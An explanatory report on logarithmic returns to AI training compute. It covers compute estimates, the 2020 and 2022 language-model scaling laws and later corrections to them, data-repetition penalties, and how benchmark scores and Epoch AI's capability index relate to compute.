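# Logarithmic returns to training compute and what each step in AI capability costs

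## What logarithmic returns to compute means

Artificial intelligence (AI) models improve as developers use more computation to train them, but each further improvement of similar size requires multiplying the computation again. If ten times as much computation raises a model's score on a typical test by some number of points, another tenfold increase raises it by roughly the same number. Researchers call this pattern logarithmic returns to compute because a logarithm turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition.

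If each equal step in capability needs ten times more computation than the last, it also needs about ten times the budget, unless chips get cheaper or training methods improve in the meantime. The pattern is therefore useful for working out how long developers can keep paying for progress and how much progress would slow if they spent less.

### Compute, loss and benchmarks

"Compute" means computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word broadly, for chips and the software and infrastructure around them. The narrower term "training compute" means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, not its speed.

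For language models there is a simple rule for estimating that total, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives as

C ≈ 6NT

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active during training, and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes. Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, are used to make a prediction. The other four are then used to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling both the number of parameters and the number of tokens quadruples the total.

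Totals this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that OpenAI used 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, an increase of a little under two orders of magnitude. The largest training run recorded by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 25 times GPT-4's.

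Most of that computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from.

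Researchers measure the success of pretraining by the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on. Haw-Shiuan Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, writes it as an average over all the tokens in a text. With T now standing for the length of that text,

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎)

The term p(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 400, its loss would be about 6. At 1 in 20, the loss would be about 3, so halving the loss here means narrowing the choice from 400 equally likely tokens to 20.

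Loss is a precise measure, but customers care about whether a model can fix software or answer a chemistry question. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of PhD-level science questions. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of correct answers, so it can't rise above 100%.

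### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of AI progress often plot compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal distance multiplies compute by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. The marks for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are therefore evenly spaced. The point halfway between 1 and 10 is about 3.2, the square root of 10, rather than 5.5 as on an ordinary axis.

A straight line on such a chart, with an ordinary vertical axis for the score S, has the equation

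S = a + b log₁₀ C

where b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Take an invented model that costs $1 million to train and scores 40 on some benchmark, and let b be 10. Assume also that the price of compute stays fixed.

| Training budget | Score | Extra spending for the latest 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40 | – |
| $10 million | 50 | $9 million |
| $100 million | 60 | $90 million |
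| $1 billion | 70 | $900 million |

These four models are evenly spaced along a straight line on the chart, but the step from the third to the fourth costs a hundred times as much as the step from the first to the second.

The same equation applies to cuts in compute. Under logarithmic returns, the loss of capability depends only on the percentage cut, not the dollar amount. Halving compute removes 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and therefore 3 points, while a 90% cut removes 10 points. A developer who goes from $10 million to $5 million loses the same 3 points as one who goes from $1 billion to $500 million, though the second saves 100 times as much money.

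Amodei illustrated the idea with steeper, hypothetical numbers, in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He added that another tenfold increase may be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's.

These charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and they are easy to misread because the more familiar kind has a logarithmic vertical axis. Charts of Moore's law, the long doubling trend in the number of transistors on a chip, are of the familiar kind, and a straight line on them means exponential growth. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Ord, 2025) contrasts the two, using examples that include a chart of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are simple for people. The points for o3 are much higher than those for o1, but they are also further to the right. The distance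 looks modest, yet the most expensive o3 setting cost more than 1,000 times as much as the cheapest o1 setting. At that setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. The compute here was used to run the models rather than train them, but the axis works the same way.

No benchmark line stays straight forever, since a score cannot pass 100%. Ord points to experiments in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. The scores were close to a straight line between about 20% and 80%, but over a wider range they formed an S-curve, flat at both ends. So the b in the equation describes the middle of a benchmark's score range. A model that already scores near 100% will gain almost nothing from ten times the compute, because the test has little room left to show improvement.

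Logarithmic returns also differ from a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, loss followed a power law so shallow that, according to *The Scaling Paradox*, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, from 6 to 5.35 and then to 4.77, whereas logarithmic returns would have cut it by the same 0.65 each time.

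### Where the observation comes from

The pattern is older than language models. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses decades of records to compare performance with computing power in computer chess, computer Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

Chess shows why the returns might be logarithmic. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves. If each player has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million, so looking two moves further takes a hundred times the work. Across 31 programs, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in Elo, the chess rating system. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had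 planned their hardware around a similar rule of 200 points per tenfold increase. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase was 246 points.

Weather forecasting has also had roughly logarithmic returns to computing power. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of each block takes eight times the computation. For forecasts three days ahead, each tenfold increase in computing power at the US weather agency was associated with an error one-third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller. The average error in these forecasts still fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, because computing power grew by almost half every year.

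Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power and 12% to everything else, including better algorithms. That split probably gives algorithms too little credit. Programs and computers improved together, so comparing ratings with computing power alone also attributes to computing power the effects of anything that rose with it. The paper cites a test that suggests a larger role for algorithms: a modern chess program on a single desktop computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. The evidence for cause and effect is stronger in weather forecasting, where the agency can run the same calculation for twice as long and see whether the forecast improves. The protein-folding result (6.7 points on a 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in computing power) is weak evidence because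 it depends on five data points.

It is also unclear from the records whether the curve is really logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data and got tiny exponents, from 0.02 for weather to 0.11 for oil drilling. The logarithmic curve fits somewhat better for chess and the power law somewhat better for Go, though the two kinds of fit are not strictly comparable. With an exponent of 0.05, the figure for chess, ten times the computing power raises a rating by 12%. For a program rated 2,000 that is 244 points, almost the same as under the logarithmic rule, but for a program rated 3,500 it is 427. The two curves are hard to tell apart within the range of the data, but forecasts based on them diverge beyond it.

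Whether returns look logarithmic also depends on the unit of measurement. An Elo gap is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of winning, and a lead of 242 points means odds of about four to one. The chess result therefore means that ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of beating the old program by about four. The same games show a logarithmic return when measured in Elo and a power law when measured in odds.

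Around 2020, language models were also found to have logarithmic returns to compute. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a group at OpenAI, including the later founders of Anthropic, was among the first to notice in 2019 and 2020 that relatively simple algorithms got better at all kinds of cognitive tasks with more computation and data. He stressed how unlikely this had seemed at the time. A chess programmer could explain the returns by counting positions, but nobody had a comparable reason to expect grammar, arithmetic and translation to improve along one smooth curve.

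The best-known short statement of this relationship is in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that these resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the computation used to run a finished model). His second observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His third was that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and he concluded from this that there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

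The first observation is incomplete as a formula because intelligence has no agreed unit, and a different unit would give a different curve, as with Elo and odds. It is better read as a summary of many benchmark charts, written by someone whose company was raising money based on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same regularity as something that could slow progress, because keeping up the same rate of improvement takes ever-larger investments, and companies may sharply reduce those investments if they fail to produce revenue.

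### From a budget to a delay

A developer turns money into AI capability in three steps. Money buys chips and electricity, which supply compute. Using more compute to train models with more parameters on more text lowers the loss. A lower loss generally goes with greater capability on benchmarks and in real work. Each step has its own conversion rate, and each can change or break down. For example, chip prices can change, good training text can run short, and benchmark scores can level off at their maximum while the models continue to improve.

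The chain can also be run in the other direction, to turn a spending cut into a delay. Suppose the invented developer's training budget normally grows tenfold every two years, but one day it halves and then resumes growing at the old pace. The budget is now 0.3 of an order of magnitude below its former path, and at one order of magnitude every 24 months, it takes about seven months to grow that much. Each model from then on arrives about seven months late. If the budget had been growing tenfold every four years, the same cut would have caused a delay of more than 14 months.

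The delay depends only on the size of the cut and how fast compute grows. The 10 points per factor of ten determine how much worse the model is on a given day, but they don't affect the delay. In practice, better algorithms also raise scores, whatever the training budget. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, they offset part of the cut and the delay is shorter than seven months. But developers find many of these improvements by running experiments, which also need compute, so a cut that also reduces compute for experiments slows both sources of progress.

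## From compute to loss

A language model's loss falls as training compute grows, along a curve regular enough that developers can predict a large model's loss by training much smaller ones. The equations for this curve come mainly from two papers, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022. Other researchers have since corrected both, but new work still starts from them.

### The 2020 law

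Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. As long as neither the size of the model nor the amount of text held a run back, the loss followed

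L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and C₀ is a constant equal to the compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1 (about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP). The value of C₀ means little because it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. The exponent determines how much each increase in compute lowers the loss.

With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2²⁰. That multiple is very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.057 from their raw results, but preferred 0.050 after correcting for the compute wasted by using a fixed batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters). At 0.057, halving the loss takes only about 190,000 times the compute.

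The shape of the network hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, so compute alone predicted it well.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. The best model size grew with compute as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice the text. Large models of the next two years fitted this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet they were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

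### The 2022 law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question with more than 400 models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (the T in C ≈ 6NT). E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from training on too little text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Researchers choose E, A, B, α and β to fit the results of their training runs.

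With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text, because 6ND has to equal C. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different durations and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine fixed budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size and rose on either side. Third, they fitted the equation above to all the results. The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. Ten times the compute should go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times the text.

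Chinchilla was trained with the same compute budget as Gopher but was a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This was only one comparison at that scale, and Chinchilla also had a slightly better training method, but it scored higher on nearly every benchmark and needed less compute to run.

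If a developer always uses the best split, the equation reduces to one in compute alone. Replacing D with C/6N and finding the N with the lowest loss gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Both reducible terms then shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, writes the result as

L = E + K C^−κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β)

K is another constant. Like the 0.050 in the 2020 law, the exponent κ sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows, but it applies only to the loss above the floor.

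### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same long schedule in every run, so a short run ended with the learning rate still high and looked worse than it should have.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the 2020 set-up and found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.84, close to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size. Then they fixed one problem at a time. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening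 phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because that phase had been too long for small models. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, the supposed cause of the discrepancy, lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned the training settings for each model size, it fell to 0.50, even with a learning rate that never declined.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a compatible answer mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings, the parameters that convert each token into numbers, out of their parameter count. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took the 2022 law, removed the embeddings from the count and looked only at models as small as those of 2020. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with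 the published 0.73. The 2020 advice described small models fairly well, but developers had applied it to large ones.

### The corrected constants

The 2022 paper also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 245 training runs from a chart, using each dot's position to find model size and compute, and its colour to find loss. They dropped five outliers and fitted the same equation to the rest.

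| | E | A | α | B | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.178 |

The original search for the best-fitting constants had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers on the 2022 paper confirmed. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. The corrected constants imply about 20, but for larger runs, of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio from 4 to 40.

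With these constants, ten times the compute removes 30% (original) or 34% (corrected) of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 or 50 times the compute, compared with a million under the 2020 law, but there is less loss to halve. At Chinchilla's budget, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.92, a cut of less than 3%. The floor, E, is also not well known, as its two estimates differ by 0.12, which is most of the reducible loss remaining at that scale.

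### Why a power law looks like a logarithm

Neither law is logarithmic. To see why they can look that way, take L = E + K C^−κ and ask how steeply the loss falls on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. The slope is

dL/d(ln C) = −κ K C^−κ = −κ(L − E)

or the exponent times the reducible loss. On a truly logarithmic curve the slope would never change. Here it shrinks exactly as fast as the reducible loss does. Under the 2020 law, which has no floor, that means 11% less slope for every tenfold increase in compute, too little to notice on a short stretch of noisy data.

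The table compares each law with a straight line that starts at the same point with the same slope. The first pair of columns uses an exponent of 0.05 and a starting loss of 6. The second pair uses the corrected 2022 constants and starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the loss is 3.49.

| Increase in compute | 2020 law | Straight line | 2022 law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
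| 2 orders of magnitude | 4.77 | 4.62 | 2.55 | 2.12 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 3.79 | 3.24 | 2.14 | 0.74 |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 2.39 | 0.47 | 1.88 | below zero |

A logarithm approximates the 2020 law well over two orders of magnitude of compute but poorly over eight. The 2022 law bends much sooner because its slope falls by a third with every order of magnitude. A straight-line approximation to it is already 17% too low after two orders of magnitude, and after four it falls below the lowest loss the law allows. An approximation that holds for about one order of magnitude is enough to analyse a 50% or even a 90% cut in compute, but it cannot explain why some benchmark scores follow a straight line over a much longer range, because the loss flattens out over that range.

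The slope formula also explains how exponents as different as 0.05 and 0.178 can describe similar models. As a share of the whole loss, the slope is κ(L − E)/L. At about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly the scale of the 2020 experiments, a third of the loss is above the floor in the corrected formula. An exponent of 0.178 applied to that third gives about the same slope as an exponent of 0.06 applied to the whole loss. Pearce and Song checked this more fully by fitting the 2020 formula, which has no floor, to losses simulated from the 2022 law, and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

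### What breaks the relation

The 2022 law assumes that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. A developer with less text than that must repeat some of it. In an earlier extension of the law, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) treated each repetition as worth less than the one before, but never as harmful.

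Repetition can in fact do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes over the same text, and found that the loss on new text eventually rose. The models were overfitting, or learning the details of their training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to other text. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty to the 2022 law:

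P × R × N/U

R is the number of repeat passes, U is the number of unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. The penalty is larger for larger models and smaller datasets. In the most detailed version of the formula, each extra pass also adds more to the penalty than the one before.

Two models, each trained on 500 million unique tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, tested the new formula against the Chinchilla formula. The model sized by the Chinchilla formula had 700 million parameters, made ten passes over the text, and ended with a loss of 3.02. The model sized by the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters, made three passes, and ended with a loss of 2.88. Compute can therefore still lower the loss when text runs short, but a developer has to use it for a larger model, and the shortage acts like a higher minimum loss.

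It is hard to say where repetition starts to hurt a frontier model, because the largest model in their main experiments had a billion parameters. The penalty also depends on training methods. Strong weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training, reduced it by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises earlier recommendations, including those of Lovelace and colleagues, for keeping the training settings the same at every scale. It also proposes another use for spare compute, which is to train several models and combine their predictions.

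The curve in C alone also assumes the best split between parameters and text, a split many developers deliberately avoid. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. By the corrected formula, a model a quarter of the optimal size, trained on four times the text, reaches the same loss as an optimal run using about half the compute.

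Gopher had the opposite problem, too many parameters and too little text, and also wasted about half of its compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures this waste by dividing the compute used by the compute an optimal run would need to reach the same loss. If a developer misses the best split between parameters and text by the same proportion every time, that ratio stays constant, and the curve shifts without changing its exponent. But if the proportion changes from one model to the next, the effect can look like a change in the returns to compute.

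Even with unlimited text and the best split, loss stays above the floor. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that the shrinking gains will eventually leave the richest companies with little advantage in capability, even if their compute keeps growing exponentially faster than everyone else's. Their argument assumes that models keep training on next-token prediction over the same kind of text, and that a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. The second assumption is doubtful. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in that distance could greatly improve quality. On that view, halving the distance from 0.16 to 0.08 is a big step, though the total loss barely changes.

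### Fits that go too far

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their law would fail at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, where it gave a lower loss than their separate law for limited data allowed. They conjectured that Transformers might reach their best possible performance near that point. Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times that much compute. The two laws conflicted because the 2020 recipe added text so slowly as compute budgets grew, and developers who switched to the 2022 recipe avoided the conflict.

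More recent fits have the same weakness when researchers extend them far beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for versions of the 2022 equation that matched the results at least as well as the version produced by the standard fitting procedure. They extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. For the same target loss, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

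Part of that spread comes from the standard fitting procedure, which can stop well short of the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of 75. These figures apply to long extrapolations. Halving a developer's compute mostly moves it back along a part of the curve that earlier runs have covered, where the fits agree much better.

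Changing the equation helps only sometimes. *Skaling* (2026) combines the exponents of the 2022 law with the way the 2020 law links model size and data. On one large set of runs, this nearly halved the error within the fitted range but barely reduced it far outside that range. Poor reporting makes it harder to tell which differences are real. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a power law, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce them.

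### Why a power law at all

Long extrapolations would be safer if a theory predicted the exponent. The most popular explanation starts from power laws in language. By Zipf's law, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) summarises how a similar pattern among tasks would shape the loss. Suppose a model needs many separate skills, and the k-th most useful one adds an amount proportional to k^−(1+a) to the loss until the model learns it. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the remaining ones together add an amount roughly proportional to n^−a. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss is a power law in model size. When a is small, rare skills account for much of the loss, and the loss falls slowly as models grow.

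*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects word frequencies to the scaling law through a chain of assumptions, but it leaves open why the information in language should follow a power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to a usable prediction. It measures how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as the context gets longer. These two measurements predict the exponent for data-limited training with no free parameters. The predictions closely matched models trained on TinyStories and WikiText, two datasets that are far smaller and less varied than frontier training mixes.

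A rival theory gives the network's structure a larger role. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that a model has to store many more features than its width has room for, and that the resulting interference adds a loss proportional to 1/width. If a network grows without changing its proportions, its parameter count rises with the cube of its width, so this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3). *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also derives an exponent of one-third for training length. If α and β are both one-third, κ is 1/6, or 0.167, which is between the original and corrected values for Chinchilla.

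The universality hypothesis is that these exponents are fixed and better data or a better architecture changes only the coefficients, such as A and B. Developers could then reduce the compute needed for every step, but each halving of the reducible loss would still multiply the required compute by the same factor. If the exponents instead depend on the statistics of the text, as in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, different training data could change that factor too.

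## From loss to measured capability

As training compute grows, loss falls more and more slowly towards its floor. Benchmark scores usually stay flat at first, then climb at a nearly steady rate, and flatten again near the top.

### The shape of a benchmark score

Suppose a model answers each question on a benchmark correctly once its ability passes that question's threshold. Most benchmarks have a few easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between, so as ability grows, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If ability grows steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the score plotted against that logarithm is an S-curve.

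The bottom of the curve is the score a model gets by guessing. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, that is about 25%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it is close to zero. Models at the bottom can differ a great deal in ability but get the same score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath although GPT-2 was much more capable. The top of the curve is often a little below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong.

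Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the curve with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the capability of the model (not compute, as in earlier formulas), and D is the difficulty of the benchmark, measured on the same scale. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score changes around that point. It is large when the questions are similarly hard, because models then become able to answer most of them at nearly the same level of capability.

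Epoch AI uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08), but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

Between 20% and 80%, the logistic curve stays within two percentage points of a straight line, so scores in this range seem to rise with the logarithm of compute. Each of the last few points takes much more capability. Going from 80% to 95% takes more than half as much extra capability as going from 20% to 80%, and going from 95% to 99% takes slightly more than going from 80% to 95%.

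High scores are also less informative. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified model of Epoch AI's data. If an AI model scored 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its ECI would be known to within about 0.75 points, compared with about 4 points if it scored 95%.

### One scale from many benchmarks

No benchmark has a straight stretch long enough to track years of progress, so Epoch AI combines many of them. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with scores for 264 models. A fitting procedure finds the values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope that best reproduce all the scores. Few models have scores on every benchmark, but many have scores on several, and these overlaps show how much harder one benchmark is than another. Exam boards use the same method, called item response theory, to compare students who sat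 different exams.

The table shows six models' scores on three mathematics benchmarks, using data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong high-school students. A dash means the data contain no score.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
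| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| o1-preview | 135 | – | 31% | – |
| o3 (high) | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

By the time of GPT-4, models had almost no room left to improve on GSM8K, while OTIS Mock AIME was still far too hard for them. Two years later, OTIS Mock AIME was nearly saturated and FrontierMath was just becoming useful. Joining the three benchmarks' S-curves end to end gives a single scale that covers more than 50 points, and any one benchmark would miss most of that range.

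The numbers on that axis are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with an ECI of 130.

A single number also can't show what a model specialises in. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. The index can also be no more realistic than its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of them,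 including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Capability against compute

The fitting procedure has no information about training compute, so the index can serve as an independent test of logarithmic returns. With F for training compute, Ho and colleagues write the relation as

C = k ln F + b

where k is the gain in capability from compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. To separate the two, they looked within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models built by the same recipe. The points lay roughly on straight lines, with k equal to 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The average is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on the scale of that paper. That is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

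Twelve models are too few to firmly establish a constant that many other estimates depend on. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so much less from compute than the older families. The difference is still visible in the scores that Epoch AI published in summer 2026. Llama 2-70B has ten times the parameters of Llama 2-7B and was trained on the same amount of text, so it took about ten times the compute, and it scores 15 ECI points higher. Llama 3.1-405B took about 50 times the compute of Llama 3.1-8B but scores only 14 points higher. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is therefore 15 points for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1, though the 90% range for each of the two smaller models is about 16 points wide or more.

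At these rates of 8 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase, the straight stretch of a benchmark's curve, from 20% to 80%, spans roughly one to one and a half orders of magnitude of compute on ARC-AGI and two to four on WeirdML.

It may seem odd that capability keeps rising steadily while the loss flattens out. The two are compatible if what matters is the ratio by which the reducible loss shrinks. Under the 2022 law, the reducible loss is L − E = K F^−κ, and taking logarithms gives

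ln(L − E) = ln K − κ ln F

If capability rises by a fixed amount each time the reducible loss halves, it is exactly linear in the logarithm of compute, even when the total loss is barely changing. The premise is a conjecture, but it fits the suggestion by Kaplan and colleagues that the loss's distance from its floor is the more meaningful measure.

### Percentage points per tenfold increase

The most quoted figures for individual benchmarks come from an early 2025 analysis, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), which compared the scores of models from many developers with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP scored no better than random guessing, and some scored worse because they didn't handle the question format correctly. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold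 increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, which consists of hard competition problems, they rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, each additional point requires about 1.21 times as much compute (10^(1/12)). Ten more points require nearly seven times as much, and halving compute lowers the score by 3.6 points. For MATH Level 5, the factor per point is about 1.15.

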